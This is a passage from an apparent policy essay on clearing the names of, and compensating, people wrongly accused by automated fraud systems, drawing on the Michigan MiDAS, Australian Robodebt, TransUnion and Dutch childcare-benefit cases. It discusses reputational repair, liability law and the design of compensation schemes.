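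Expungement may still have helped the people in Michigan. But a clean record helps only someone who is applying for something, and applicants may gain more than others would, so the 22% figure is a poor forecast for an automatic scheme that covers everyone. The Californian results are also limited, because a reduced felony still leaves a misdemeanour on the record.

Agan and colleagues found a benefit only in work through online platforms such as delivery apps, which often check an applicant's criminal record but not their employment history. Other employers look at both. By the time a record disappears, the person may have spent years out of work or in worse jobs, and that remains on their CV.

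Bankruptcy records show a similar contrast. In the United States, credit bureaus remove one type of bankruptcy from people's files after seven years and another after ten, so researchers can compare people who lose the mark with similar people who still have it. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) found that removal led to large increases in credit limits and borrowing, but only small effects on employment and earnings. An earlier version of the paper explained that lenders rely mainly on credit reports, while employers use many other sources of information. *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals* (Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney, 2017), a separate study of 246,000 people, also found higher credit scores and more borrowing after bureaus removed bankruptcies and other serious marks.

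The credit results probably apply to Ruth. A lender that has never met her relies on her file, so once the false debt is removed, the lender has little reason to treat her differently from anyone else. She may even do better than the people in these studies, because their bankruptcies were real signs of financial trouble.

The employment results are harder to apply to Ruth's case. She lost her job because of the accusation, and correcting her record will not fill the gap in her work history. However, an old conviction may be accurate evidence about someone, and employers may notice related problems after it disappears, whereas Ruth has no such problems. The records in these studies had also usually existed for years, while hers lasted eleven months. The Pennsylvania study is the closest to her situation because it concerned people whom no court had convicted, some of whom must have been innocent.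 NBER's *Does Remediation of Criminal Records Raise Job Prospects?* notes that employers are less likely to hire someone who has been charged, even without a conviction. If sealing those records after several years did not help on average, agencies should concentrate on correcting errors before people lose their jobs.

### Apologies, replies and meetings

A private apology is the simplest form of reputational repair. Clow writes in *Public perception of wrongful conviction* that many wrongly convicted people want one. It can matter a great deal to the recipient, but it doesn't change the opinions of neighbours who never see it.

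A public apology can let everyone know what really caused the accusation. The agency could publish a statement that its program had wrongly accused people who were paid every two weeks, without naming any of them. Ruth could then show the statement to sceptical neighbours. Naming her would do more to restore her reputation among people who had heard about her case, but it would also reveal the case to people who hadn't.

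In a case brought by a Latvian journalist, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on 4 October 2024 that an apology can sometimes count as compensation. According to the law firm Härting, a campaign video had depicted him without his consent and stayed online after he objected. The legal publisher Lexxion reports that he sought compensation from PTAC, Latvia's consumer protection agency, for damage to his reputation.

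The court held that breaking the GDPR is not in itself damage, so a claimant has to show that they suffered some. An apology can be sufficient compensation for non-material damage, such as distress or injury to reputation, if the person's earlier situation cannot be restored. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) stresses that the apology must compensate the person in full. If it does not, a court has to add money. Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 119* adds that an organisation's attitude and motives cannot reduce the compensation below the actual damage, so an agency that made an honest mistake still owes full compensation.

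The ruling leaves national courts to decide when an apology is enough. A prompt public apology might fully compensate someone for a few days of embarrassment, but a letter seems unlikely to fully compensate Ruth for eleven months in which people thought she was a thief.

A right of reply lets someone answer a published accusation where it appeared. French law requires newspapers to print replies from people they name. The US Supreme Court struck down a similar Florida law in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) because it interfered with editors' choice of what to print. A reply has the advantage of reaching much the same readers as the accusation, but it is still a denial by the accused, and the senator's denial did not work very well even with a letter from prosecutors. Ruth's reply would be stronger if it quoted the agency's admission and explained the problem with two-weekly pay.

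In restorative justice, the people responsible for harm meet those they hurt, listen to them, answer their questions and discuss what would help. In the first volume of its report, the Horizon inquiry asked the government, the Post Office and Fujitsu to publish plans for restorative justice by the end of October 2025. A meeting may give a postmaster answers that a payment would not, but it will not change customers' opinion of the postmaster unless they hear about it. Meetings should be voluntary, since some victims never want to see the organisation's staff again.

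### Name-clearing hearings and Paul v. Davis

In the United States, a person the government has publicly accused can sometimes demand a hearing to clear their name. The Supreme Court limited this right in *Paul v. Davis* (1976).

Police in the Louisville area sent about 800 merchants a flyer showing "active shoplifters". It included a photograph of Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer who had been arrested for shoplifting but never convicted. A judge dismissed the charge shortly after the flyer went out. Davis kept his job, though his supervisor warned him not to get into a similar situation again. He sued, arguing that the police had damaged his reputation without due process.

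The court ruled against him five to three. It held that damage to reputation alone does not take away the "liberty" or "property" that the Constitution protects. The government must also have changed the person's legal rights or status, for instance by dismissing them from a public job. Lawyers call this combination "stigma-plus".

Ruth would have a good argument that she meets the test, because the agency took her tax refund and part of her wages as well as calling her a fraudster. If it had only published her name, she probably would not, even if every employer in town had then refused to hire her. The rule's main weakness is that it largely ignores the harm caused by private people who believe a public accusation, which is most of the harm such an accusation does.

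Listing someone in a database can meet the stigma-plus test if the law attaches consequences to the listing. A California court declared Craig and Wendy Humphries factually innocent of child abuse, but their names stayed on a state index of suspected abusers. A federal appeals court held in 2009 that their listing met the test, partly because some agencies had to consult the index before granting licences. It also held that the state had violated their rights by giving them no fair way to challenge the listing.

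Winning the right to a hearing may not achieve much. In employment cases, the hearing gives the person a chance to refute the accusation, but not a right to get the job back. If nobody reports on the hearing, neighbours will not know it took place. A useful hearing would end with a written finding that the person could show to others, and the agency would send it to everyone who had received the accusation.

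### Whether publicity spreads the accusation

A public correction can tell people about an accusation they had never heard. Nyhan and Reifler's results suggest roughly when this risk is worth taking. Among people who knew the rumour, the denial and the prosecutors' letter raised the senator's rating by 0.19 points, but even then they rated him 0.39 points lower than people who had never heard it. If the same figures held on Ruth's street, a notice saying only that the agency had cleared her would improve her average standing if more than two thirds of its readers already knew about the accusation (0.39 ÷ 0.58).

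On the researchers' main estimates, a notice that also explains the true cause would carry little risk, because people who read the rumour and the full explanation thought no worse of the senator than people who had read neither. On estimates weighted to represent the US population, such a notice would help only if at least about two fifths of readers already knew the rumour, compared with about four fifths for a bare denial. These thresholds are very uncertain because they come from one experiment about an invented politician, but both sets of estimates favour explaining the cause.

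Some organisations try to avoid the problem by leaving the accusation out of the correction. This makes sense for readers who have never heard the accusation, but it may be a mistake for those who have. The psychologists Ullrich Ecker, Joshua Hogan and Stephan Lewandowsky found that a retraction worked better when it reminded readers of the false claim (discussed by the American public broadcaster WPSU, 2017). For anyone who has heard the story, "Ruth did not commit benefit fraud" is therefore better than "Ruth's case is now closed".

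Ruth should decide how public the correction is. She knows better than the agency who has heard the accusation, and she will live with the results. People also differ in how much they worry about their reputation. In *Evil is Real and Attitude is Everything* (2026), only six of 56 exonerees mentioned stigma when describing the negative consequences of their wrongful convictions. The question was open-ended, so others may have experienced stigma without mentioning it, but some people would rather spend their energy on other things.

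The harmed person should choose how publicly the agency clears her name, partly because the agency has its own reason to prefer silence. It should offer her a private letter, corrections sent to people she names, or a public statement that includes her name, and let her change her mind later. If she does not reply, it should correct the records and tell the organisations that received the finding, but not publish her name. Whatever she chooses for her own case, the agency should publish an account of the fault, because other claimants need to know about it.

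### A clearance letter for Ruth

Ruth can use a letter even if she wants no publicity. She does not need to show it to an employer who cannot find out about the accusation, since Kukucka and colleagues' result suggests that even a story of innocence can count against an applicant. The letter is more useful when a background check shows the finding, a landlord asks about the debt, or an interviewer asks why she left the shop. The agency should let her check the text before sending it, and give her a shorter version without the paragraph about her job.

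> **From the Director of the State Benefit Agency**
>
> **Correction of a false fraud finding against Ruth [surname]**
>
> To whom it may concern:
>
> Ruth [surname] did not commit benefit fraud. She reported her earnings honestly and owes this agency nothing. We accused her by mistake.
>
> Her employer paid her every two weeks, but we required her to report her earnings every week. She divided each payment equally between the two weeks. Our computer program compared her figures with her employer's weekly figures and wrongly treated the differences as fraud. Her total was correct. Nobody here checked the case before we recorded the finding.
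>
> We then ordered her employer to deduct money from her wages, and she lost her job. We have no evidence that she did anything wrong there.
>
> We cancelled the finding on [date] and returned the money we had taken. If you hold a record of the finding or the debt, please correct it and tell anyone to whom you sent it. Please do not count our mistake against her.
>
> I apologise to her for the harm we caused.
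>
> To confirm that this letter is genuine, call the main number on our official website and quote reference [number]. Our staff will confirm its contents but will not discuss anything else about her.
>
> [Name and signature]
> Director

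## Making the responsible organisation pay

Ruth's letter clears her name, but nobody has compensated her for her other losses, such as missed wages. If the agency refuses to pay, she can sue or hope that a regulator acts.

### What Ruth would have to prove

The most obvious claim is negligence, which makes careless people and organisations pay for the harm they cause. In most English-speaking countries, Ruth would have to show that the agency owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her loss, and that courts compensate that kind of loss. Automated decisions can make each of these hard to show.

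Duty of care is often the first obstacle in a claim against a benefit agency. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, cited a line of Australian rulings that officials owe no such duty when they decide benefit claims, partly because claimants can appeal. Appeals may be an adequate substitute for the duty when one official makes one mistake, but they are a poor one when a program repeats the mistake thousands of times and the agency ignores the appeal results. By May 2017, a tribunal had rejected the method behind Australia's Robodebt scheme about 29 times, but the government kept using it until November 2019.

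An error does not prove a breach, since even a carefully run system will flag some honest people. Ruth would have to show that a reasonable agency would have tested its program on people paid every two weeks, or had someone read her file. The best evidence would be test results, error rates and earlier complaints, all of which the agency holds.

Causation is especially hard to prove for a lost job. Suppose 100 people lose their jobs in the year after being wrongly flagged, and 60 would have lost them anyway. Each can show only a 40% chance that the flag was the cause. Courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so all 100 could lose their claims, even though 40 of them lost their jobs because of the flag. Ruth's case is stronger than most because the owner let her go soon after the agency ordered him to deduct money from her wages, but he could still say the reason was slow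 business.

Negligence law readily compensates physical injury and property damage, but it often excludes purely financial loss and distress that falls short of a psychiatric illness. Damage to reputation mostly falls under defamation law, which often protects official reports made in good faith.

### Immunity, secrecy and the software supplier

A government may also have immunity. American states generally do not have to pay damages unless they have agreed to be sued, and individual officials are often immune unless they violated a clearly established right. Britain has no such general immunity, but its courts are slow to find that a public body owed someone a duty of care.

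Secrecy makes every part of the claim harder. In the collection of cases described earlier, challengers who obtained no evidence about the system won only one case in 11. A claimant can usually ask a court to order disclosure, but often only after filing a claim detailed enough to survive a request to dismiss it.

An agency that bought its software may blame the supplier, and the supplier may reply that it built what the agency ordered and that the agency chose to skip human checks. Both may be right. Ruth has no contract with the supplier, so she would need some other legal basis for suing it. One may be available in employment cases. In 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, because Workday might have acted as the employers' agent. A simpler rule would make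 each party responsible for the decision liable for the full loss and let them divide the bill among themselves.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud cases

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide that people had committed fraud. The state later acknowledged that nobody had checked the system's conclusions, according to the local news outlet Bridge Michigan.

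Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people and had an error rate of 93%. That rate is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not of all the claims MiDAS processed, and it comes from the agency's first review, which covered about 22,000 automatic findings. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

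A larger review gave somewhat different figures, which Robert Charette reported in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. MiDAS made 40,195 fraud findings on its own, of which 85% were wrong. Staff played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong. Human involvement seems to have helped, but a process that still wrongly accuses people in 44% of its fraud findings is very bad.

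Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the state in September 2015. Michigan law gave them six months from the event that caused the harm to file a claim or give notice of one. The state argued that the six months had begun when the agency issued its fraud notices, which would have made the claims too late. In April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the period began when the agency first took a claimant's money.

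The 2019 ruling let the case proceed but excluded most of the people MiDAS had accused. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, the class was limited to people whose money the state had first collected on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the suit. The automatic findings had begun in October 2013. Someone whose first deduction came on 2 March 2015 could get nothing from the case, even if the state kept taking her wages for another year. The ruling also excluded people the agency had accused but never collected from.

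In a second ruling, in July 2022, the court held by four votes to three that people could claim damages from the state for breaches of the Michigan constitution, which the state had disputed. In October the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

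About 3,200 people, roughly 8% of the 40,000, shared the money, receiving an average of $6,250 each before lawyers' fees. Their lawyer, Michael Pitt, told Bridge Michigan that all of them would receive "more than 100 percent of their losses", with more for those who had suffered a traumatic event. He was probably counting only the money the state had taken. Carr describes claimants who lost their homes or went bankrupt, and a few thousand dollars would not cover those losses.

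The case for a short time limit is weak here. Governments need to know what they owe, and old claims are hard to investigate, but the mediator had detailed records of how many people MiDAS had affected and how much the state had taken from them. A fairer limit would start when the agency tells someone that its finding was wrong, since many people would need much longer than six months to discover that a faulty program was to blame.

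### How Robodebt produced false debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government compared the earnings that benefit claimants had reported with fortnightly averages from their tax records. If a claimant could not explain a difference, the government demanded repayment.

The person described earlier earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and a claimant can earn A$100 before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. The person had no earnings while claiming, so the correct benefit was A$500 for each of the 13 fortnights.

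Robodebt would average the year's A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, giving A$1,000 per fortnight. At that income, the benefit would fall by (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450, from A$500 to A$50. The government would then demand 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 from someone who owed nothing.

Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but few of them claim unemployment benefits. It also works badly for students, as an article in the Australian policy blog Austaxpolicy points out, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student who worked full time until starting a course in February could appear to have earned those wages while studying.

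The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Some of these people did owe money, but the debts were unlawful because averaged income could not prove it.

### The first Robodebt settlement

The law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action on 19 November 2019. Eight days later the government conceded a separate test case, and in May 2020 it promised to refund the money it had collected. Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, credit the litigation with achieving what tribunal rulings, news reports and an ombudsman's report had not. The government formally made the refunds through a programme separate from the litigation, but the timing supports their view.

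The two sides settled on the first day of the trial in November 2020. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds. Murphy approved the deal the following June.

Since the government had already promised to refund the debts, the main claim left was for interest. A barrister appointed by the court to represent the claimants' interests estimated that the government had held about A$721 million for one to three years. At 5.5% a year, the interest would be between A$40 million and A$119 million, so the A$112 million settlement was close to the most the claimants could expect for interest. After A$8.4 million in legal costs, it came to about A$260 each for roughly 394,000 people.

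That paid people for the use of their money, but not for the distress of being treated as cheats by the government. Murphy thought the claim for distress would probably fail because it depended on negligence. The claimants had also alleged that ministers and officials knew the scheme was unlawful, which could have justified further damages. He saw little evidence of this, and wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

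About 202,000 other members of the class received nothing and lost their right to sue. The government had calculated their final debts from pay slips and other information they had supplied. Their lawyers argued that the original unlawful demand tainted these debts, but Murphy considered the argument weak.

### New evidence and a second settlement

A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents, investigated the scheme from August 2022 to July 2023. It released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. In late 2014, government lawyers had warned that averaging might not be lawful. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal sent to the Cabinet soon afterwards left this out and stated that how officials assessed income would not change.

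These documents supported a claim of misfeasance in public office, which is more serious than negligence. The claimant has to show that an official exceeded their powers, knew this or was recklessly indifferent to it, and knew that people would probably suffer harm or recklessly ignored that risk. Beach thought the claim was stronger for the years after 2017, when the scheme's problems were well known.

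According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, the claimants did not have this evidence earlier because it was "not relevant to the claim made". That is hard to reconcile with their express allegation, made by September 2020, that ministers and officials knew the debts were unlawful. Documents containing legal warnings would seem highly relevant to that allegation.

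In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the first settlement. The government agreed to a new deal before the appeal was heard. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral", although the government did not admit liability in the settlement.

On 23 June 2026 Beach set aside the first settlement and approved the second. The government will pay a further A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million to run the scheme and up to A$13.5 million in legal costs. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000 and the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That total roughly equals the two settlements plus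 the A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts, so most of it is money the government had no right to demand.

Some of the compensation will go to Omni Bridgeway, which funded the second round of litigation in return for a share of the proceeds. It asked for A$71.25 million, or 15%. The government and the barristers representing the class argued that its fee should depend on the roughly A$5.9 million it had invested. Beach allowed A$35 million, about six times that investment, which leaves about A$440 million for claimants. Omni Bridgeway has since appealed (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

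Beach accepted that probably no other funder would have taken the case, which makes a return of six times the funder's investment more reasonable than it sounds. In Australia the loser usually has to pay the winner's legal costs, and Fraser and Stardust list that risk among the main barriers to suing over automated decisions. If everyone who registered were eligible, the remaining money would average about A$3,500 per person, 13 times the average from the first settlement.

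### When to reopen a settlement

There would be no A$475 million if the first settlement had been final. But settlements need to be reasonably final, because an organisation that expects to pay twice will offer less the first time, and because claimants want the case to end.

Beach did not have to resolve this conflict, because both sides agreed to the change, nobody else stood to lose, and the government let people keep what they had already received. The proposed appeal would have raised the harder question of whether a judge who had seen the new evidence would have approved the old settlement. That seems to me the right question for contested cases too.

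A settlement should be reopened only if new evidence reveals a more serious wrong or a much larger loss, the organisation held that evidence all along, and the claimants had no reasonable way of getting it. These conditions would keep such cases rare. Robodebt probably meets all three, but a claimant who regrets accepting a low offer would not. An organisation could also protect itself by disclosing what it knows before it settles.

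Few claimants can count on a royal commission to find documents showing what the organisation knew. Their lawyers could ask for a clause that reopens the settlement if the organisation is later found to have withheld such evidence. If it refused, the lawyers would have a reason to keep looking for that evidence.

### False terrorist alerts at TransUnion

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer refused to sell to him because his TransUnion credit report carried an alert that his name matched one on a US government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. Ramirez's wife bought the car instead. TransUnion had compared only first and last names to produce the alert.

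Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 others with similar alerts. A jury awarded each of them about $7,300, or more than $60 million in all, and an appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that most of them could not claim damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential lenders during the seven months for which the two sides agreed on figures. There was no proof that anyone outside the company had seen the alerts on the other 6,332.

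Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared those alerts to an insulting letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. Federal courts can award damages only for concrete harm, and he held that an unseen alert had caused none. The risk that TransUnion would send it later could justify an order to correct the file, but not damages.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a credit bureau keeps files to sell them. The bureau sent out reports on about 23% of the class in seven months. If that rate had continued and everyone had been equally likely to apply for credit, a false alert left in place for two years would have had about a 58% chance of reaching a lender. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in his dissent that Congress had given each person a right to an accurate file, and that a violation of that right was enough to let them sue. The law professors Daniel Solove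 and Danielle Citron also criticised the ruling for weakening the private lawsuits that Congress had authorised to enforce the law.

Kavanaugh's rule reserves damages for people who have suffered harm. Its main practical fault is that claimants have to prove who saw the error, even though the company holds the records. Ruth could probably meet the test if a lender had seen the false debt. The ruling binds only federal courts, so some people may be able to sue in a state court instead.

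### Compensation in the European Union

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim for financial loss and non-material damage. They must prove that an organisation broke the regulation and that this caused the damage. The organisation then has to pay unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. If several organisations share responsibility for the same processing, each is liable for the whole loss, so a deployer and a supplier cannot each send the claimant to the other.

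The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. In *Quirin Privatbank* (September 2025), a bank employee sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone else who knew the applicant. The court held that worry or annoyance can count as damage, including when it comes from harm to reputation, if the person proves both the feelings and their negative consequences. Someone in the position of the 6,332 Americans might therefore have a claim in Europe.

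The payments are often small. In January 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice left in place an award of €500 to a woman whom a telecoms company had reported to the credit agency SCHUFA over a disputed debt. She had asked for €6,000. Many people would not sue for €500 without free legal help.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and the manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. If the manufacturer refuses to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

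These rules would solve several of Ruth's problems of proof, but they cover only death, personal injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so if the false accusation had made Ruth clinically depressed, she might claim for the depression and for wages she lost through it. She could not claim under the directive for her job, which she lost because the shop owner distrusted her. A manufacturer might also argue that a fraud program is not unsafe just because it makes accusations.

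Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring negligence claims under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that an organisation's fault had caused a system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. If it had passed, Ruth would still have had to prove that she lost the job because of the output.

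### Losses that still go unpaid

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Lost income | Damaged reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, breach, causation and a recognised harm | Often excluded unless it follows an injury | Rarely covered |
| Return of money | The organisation had no right to take it | Not covered | Not covered |
| Misfeasance in public office | An official knew of the unlawfulness and likely harm, or was reckless | Covered if proved | Possibly covered |
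| US credit reporting law | A breach of the Act and resulting harm | Covered if proved | Usually requires that someone else saw the error |
| GDPR | A breach that caused damage | Covered if proved | Covered, often for small sums |
| EU product liability | A defect that caused injury, property damage or data loss | Only if it follows from that damage | Not covered |

Several of these laws allow claims for lost income, but claimants have to prove why an employer rejected or dismissed them, and employers seldom write down that they distrusted someone. A legislature could reverse the burden of proof for a limited period. If someone lost a job within six months of their employer learning of a false accusation, the organisation that made the accusation would have to pay unless it could show another cause. It would sometimes pay for a job the person would have lost anyway, but that seems a fair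 risk for it to bear, especially if the law capped the payment at, say, a year's wages.

Damage to reputation is harder to value than lost wages, because no pay slip records it. A court can put a figure on distress, but it cannot easily count the neighbours who stopped speaking to the claimant or the employers who never called.

### Regulators' orders and private lawsuits

A regulator can demand documents and order changes without waiting for a victim to prove a loss. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Staff had followed some of them around stores, searched them or called the police. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for security, which protected future customers better than a few lawsuits would have. The order did not require Rite Aid to pay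 the customers it had already accused.

Fines often don't compensate victims. The €3.7 million fine on the Dutch tax authority moved money from one part of the state to another. Some regulators can order compensation, though. In October 2023, a TransUnion company that screens tenants agreed to pay $15 million over inaccurate reports, including $11 million for consumers.

Private lawsuits can win money for individuals and can go ahead when a regulator loses interest or staff, as the CFPB did in 2025. But they are slow. The Michigan claimants waited more than eight years, and the last Robodebt payments may come in 2028. Most claimants settle, so courts seldom decide what the law requires. Fraser and Stardust note that the first Robodebt settlement created no binding law.

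Investigations and lawsuits work better together. The royal commission could not award compensation, but its documents turned a claim for interest into one for deliberate or reckless wrongdoing. A regulator investigating a faulty system could also help claimants by publishing its evidence and pausing the time limit for lawsuits until it finishes. With such a pause, Michigan's six-month limit would have excluded far fewer people.

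## Deciding who qualifies and how much to pay

A government or company that has wronged thousands of people can set up a compensation scheme so that they don't all have to sue. It then has to decide who qualifies, which losses to pay for and how much proof to ask for. Asking for too little proof means paying people it never wronged, but asking for too much makes people like Ruth prove their innocence a second time.

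### What a payment can cover

The simplest payment is a refund of the money the organisation took, with interest. It should include any penalties. Ruth's agency demanded $3,000, of which $2,400 was a penalty, so refunding only the alleged overpayment would return a fifth of the money.

Other losses are harder to price. Lost earnings include lower pay in later jobs as well as the months without work. Someone who sold a home or business in a hurry has lost the difference between the sale price and its real value, and a business owner may also have lost years of profit. Health costs cover treatment and therapy. For distress and damage to reputation, the scheme has to choose a figure, such as a set amount for each year the trouble lasted.

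Cancelling a false debt is not compensation, because the person never owed the money. Many people also run up real debts because of the false one, and their creditors can take the compensation. A family that receives €30,000 but owes €45,000 may lose the whole payment and still owe €15,000. The scheme therefore has to deal with the creditors before it pays, or at the same time. Some people also need practical support, such as help finding a home, a job or a doctor, which money alone may not get them quickly.

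### A fixed sum or an individual assessment

A fixed-sum offer pays everyone who qualifies the same amount, without calculating individual losses. An individual assessment uses evidence to work out a person's actual loss. Fixed sums are quicker, but individual assessments can pay more to people who lost a lot.

Suppose Ruth's agency has refunded the $3,000, and these are her remaining losses:

| Loss | True amount | Amount an assessor accepts |
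|---|---|---|
| Interest on the money the agency held | $100 | $100 |
| Wages from the shop | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Interest and fees on her rent loan | $900 | $900 |
| Counselling | $1,000 | $500 |
| Distress and damaged reputation | $6,000 | $3,500 |
| **Total** | **$20,000** | **$14,000** |

The assessor cuts her wage claim because the shop owner says he would have reduced her hours that winter anyway. Her counsellor's notes also mention that she had earlier lost a full-time job, so the assessor attributes only half of the counselling cost to the agency. She can prove 70% of her true loss.

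The alternative is a fixed sum of $12,000. Ruth needs to know how long each option would take. Britain's Group Litigation Order Scheme, for postmasters who had joined the lawsuit against the Post Office, offers both. From registration to final payment, fixed-sum claims took an average of 224 working days (about ten and a half months), and fully assessed claims took 521 (just over two years). The method may not explain the whole difference, since people with large and complicated losses have more reason to choose an assessment.

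At those speeds, Ruth would wait 14 more months for another $2,000. If she has been living on money borrowed at 15% interest, owing $12,000 for those months would cost her $2,100, so she should take the fixed sum. Someone who lost a $60,000 business and could also prove 70% of the loss would get $42,000 from an assessment and should wait. Someone who lost $5,000 would get $7,000 more than their loss by taking the fixed sum.

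Overpaying people with small losses seems acceptable if it speeds up payment. It is worse if a person with a large loss takes the fixed sum because she is about to be evicted. The agency could give her the $12,000 at once as an interim payment and let her claim the rest later, but then nearly everyone would have a reason to ask for an assessment, and the queue would grow. Limiting assessments to people with some evidence of a much larger loss would keep the queue shorter.

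### The Dutch €30,000 payment

The recovery operation for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal has used both methods on a large scale. The tax authority had falsely accused parents, stopped their benefits and demanded repayment. This led to serious financial trouble, divorces and the removal of children from their parents' custody, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). When the government decided in 2020 to compensate the victims, it expected several thousand. About 69,600 people applied, and by the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 as victims.

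Each application began with a quick first check, and parents who passed it got a flat €30,000. Officials then carried out a full review, examining what had happened in each year and asking the parent for their own account. A caseworker apologised on behalf of the government if the parent turned out to be a victim.

The Ministerie van Financiën's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), sets out the formula used in the full review. Parents received the benefit they had wrongly lost, plus 25% of that amount for financial harm and €500 for every half-year of trouble, counted from the first bad news to the decision on the review. Anyone whose total was less than €30,000 received €30,000.

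Suppose a parent wrongly lost €8,000 and the trouble lasted 12 years. The formula gives 8,000 + 2,000 + (24 × 500) = €22,000, which is below the minimum, so the parent gets the minimum instead. If the parent had lost €40,000, the total would be €62,000. About 60% of recognised parents received the minimum, and the average award was about €40,400.

The half-yearly amount should make delay expensive for the government, but for most parents it didn't, because the formula gave them less than the €30,000 minimum. The parent in the example would have had to wait another eight years for the formula to reach that amount. A minimum this high also raises the stakes of deciding who qualifies, because a parent who narrowly fails misses out on the full €30,000.

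The first check missed 14,805 parents who later passed the full review, according to answers to MPs in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). They make up about a third of all recognised parents, and roughly 43% of those who failed the first check and went on to a full review. Another 5,286 people gave up after failing the first check. They probably had weaker cases on average, but if one in five would have passed the full review, about 1,000 victims got nothing.

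### Debts, children and practical help

The government also helped recognised parents with their debts. Creditors had to stop collecting for a year, public bodies cancelled what parents owed them, and the state took over many private debts. By March 2026 it had handled 99% of public-debt cases, and 99% of parents who had reported private debts had received a decision.

Children of recognised parents receive between €2,000 and €10,000 each, depending on their age. Some left college early because of the trouble at home. Dutch students must repay their student grant if they don't graduate, but affected young people can ask the student finance agency to turn it into a gift. MPs wanted a better process for this, but in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament of 3 July, the state secretary pointed to a new telephone line and asked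 for time to see how it worked. Former partners and bereaved relatives can receive separate payments, and local councils help families with money, family life, work, housing and health.

By the end of 2025 the whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion, of which only €1.7 billion went on the €30,000 payments and the full reviews. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the expected total is approaching €12 billion. When MPs asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives, Sandra Palmen, the junior finance minister in charge of the recovery, said she could not give a number. Debt decisions are easy to count but are weak evidence of how families are doing.

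### The change to standard amounts

The formula does not cover losses such as a home, a career or a business. Parents with such losses could claim extra damages, and for years a committee, the Commissie Werkelijke Schade, assessed many of these claims individually. Palmen estimated in July 2026 that clearing the committee's queue would have taken at least another ten to twenty years.

In January 2025 an advisory commission, named after its chair, Van Dam, recommended standard amounts instead. Since December 2025, parents have been able to claim a set sum for each harmful event, such as losing a home. They can claim through the government's website, MijnHerstel, or through SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which listens to their story and works out the sum. Both routes use the same list of amounts and are meant to end in a settlement that the parent signs, although parents can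 ask for a formal decision instead.

Parents whose losses are much larger than the standard amounts can ask for an individual calculation. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), an earlier letter of 17 March, warned that this would take longer and could produce a lower figure than the standard offer, and that parents who chose it could not go back to that offer.

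This rule keeps the queue short by discouraging people from asking for a calculation. But it puts the risk on the parents with the largest losses, some of whom can't afford to lose a guaranteed payment. The ministry could let them keep, say, 80% of the standard offer whatever the calculation showed. They would still risk losing the other 20%, so few would ask for a calculation without good reason.

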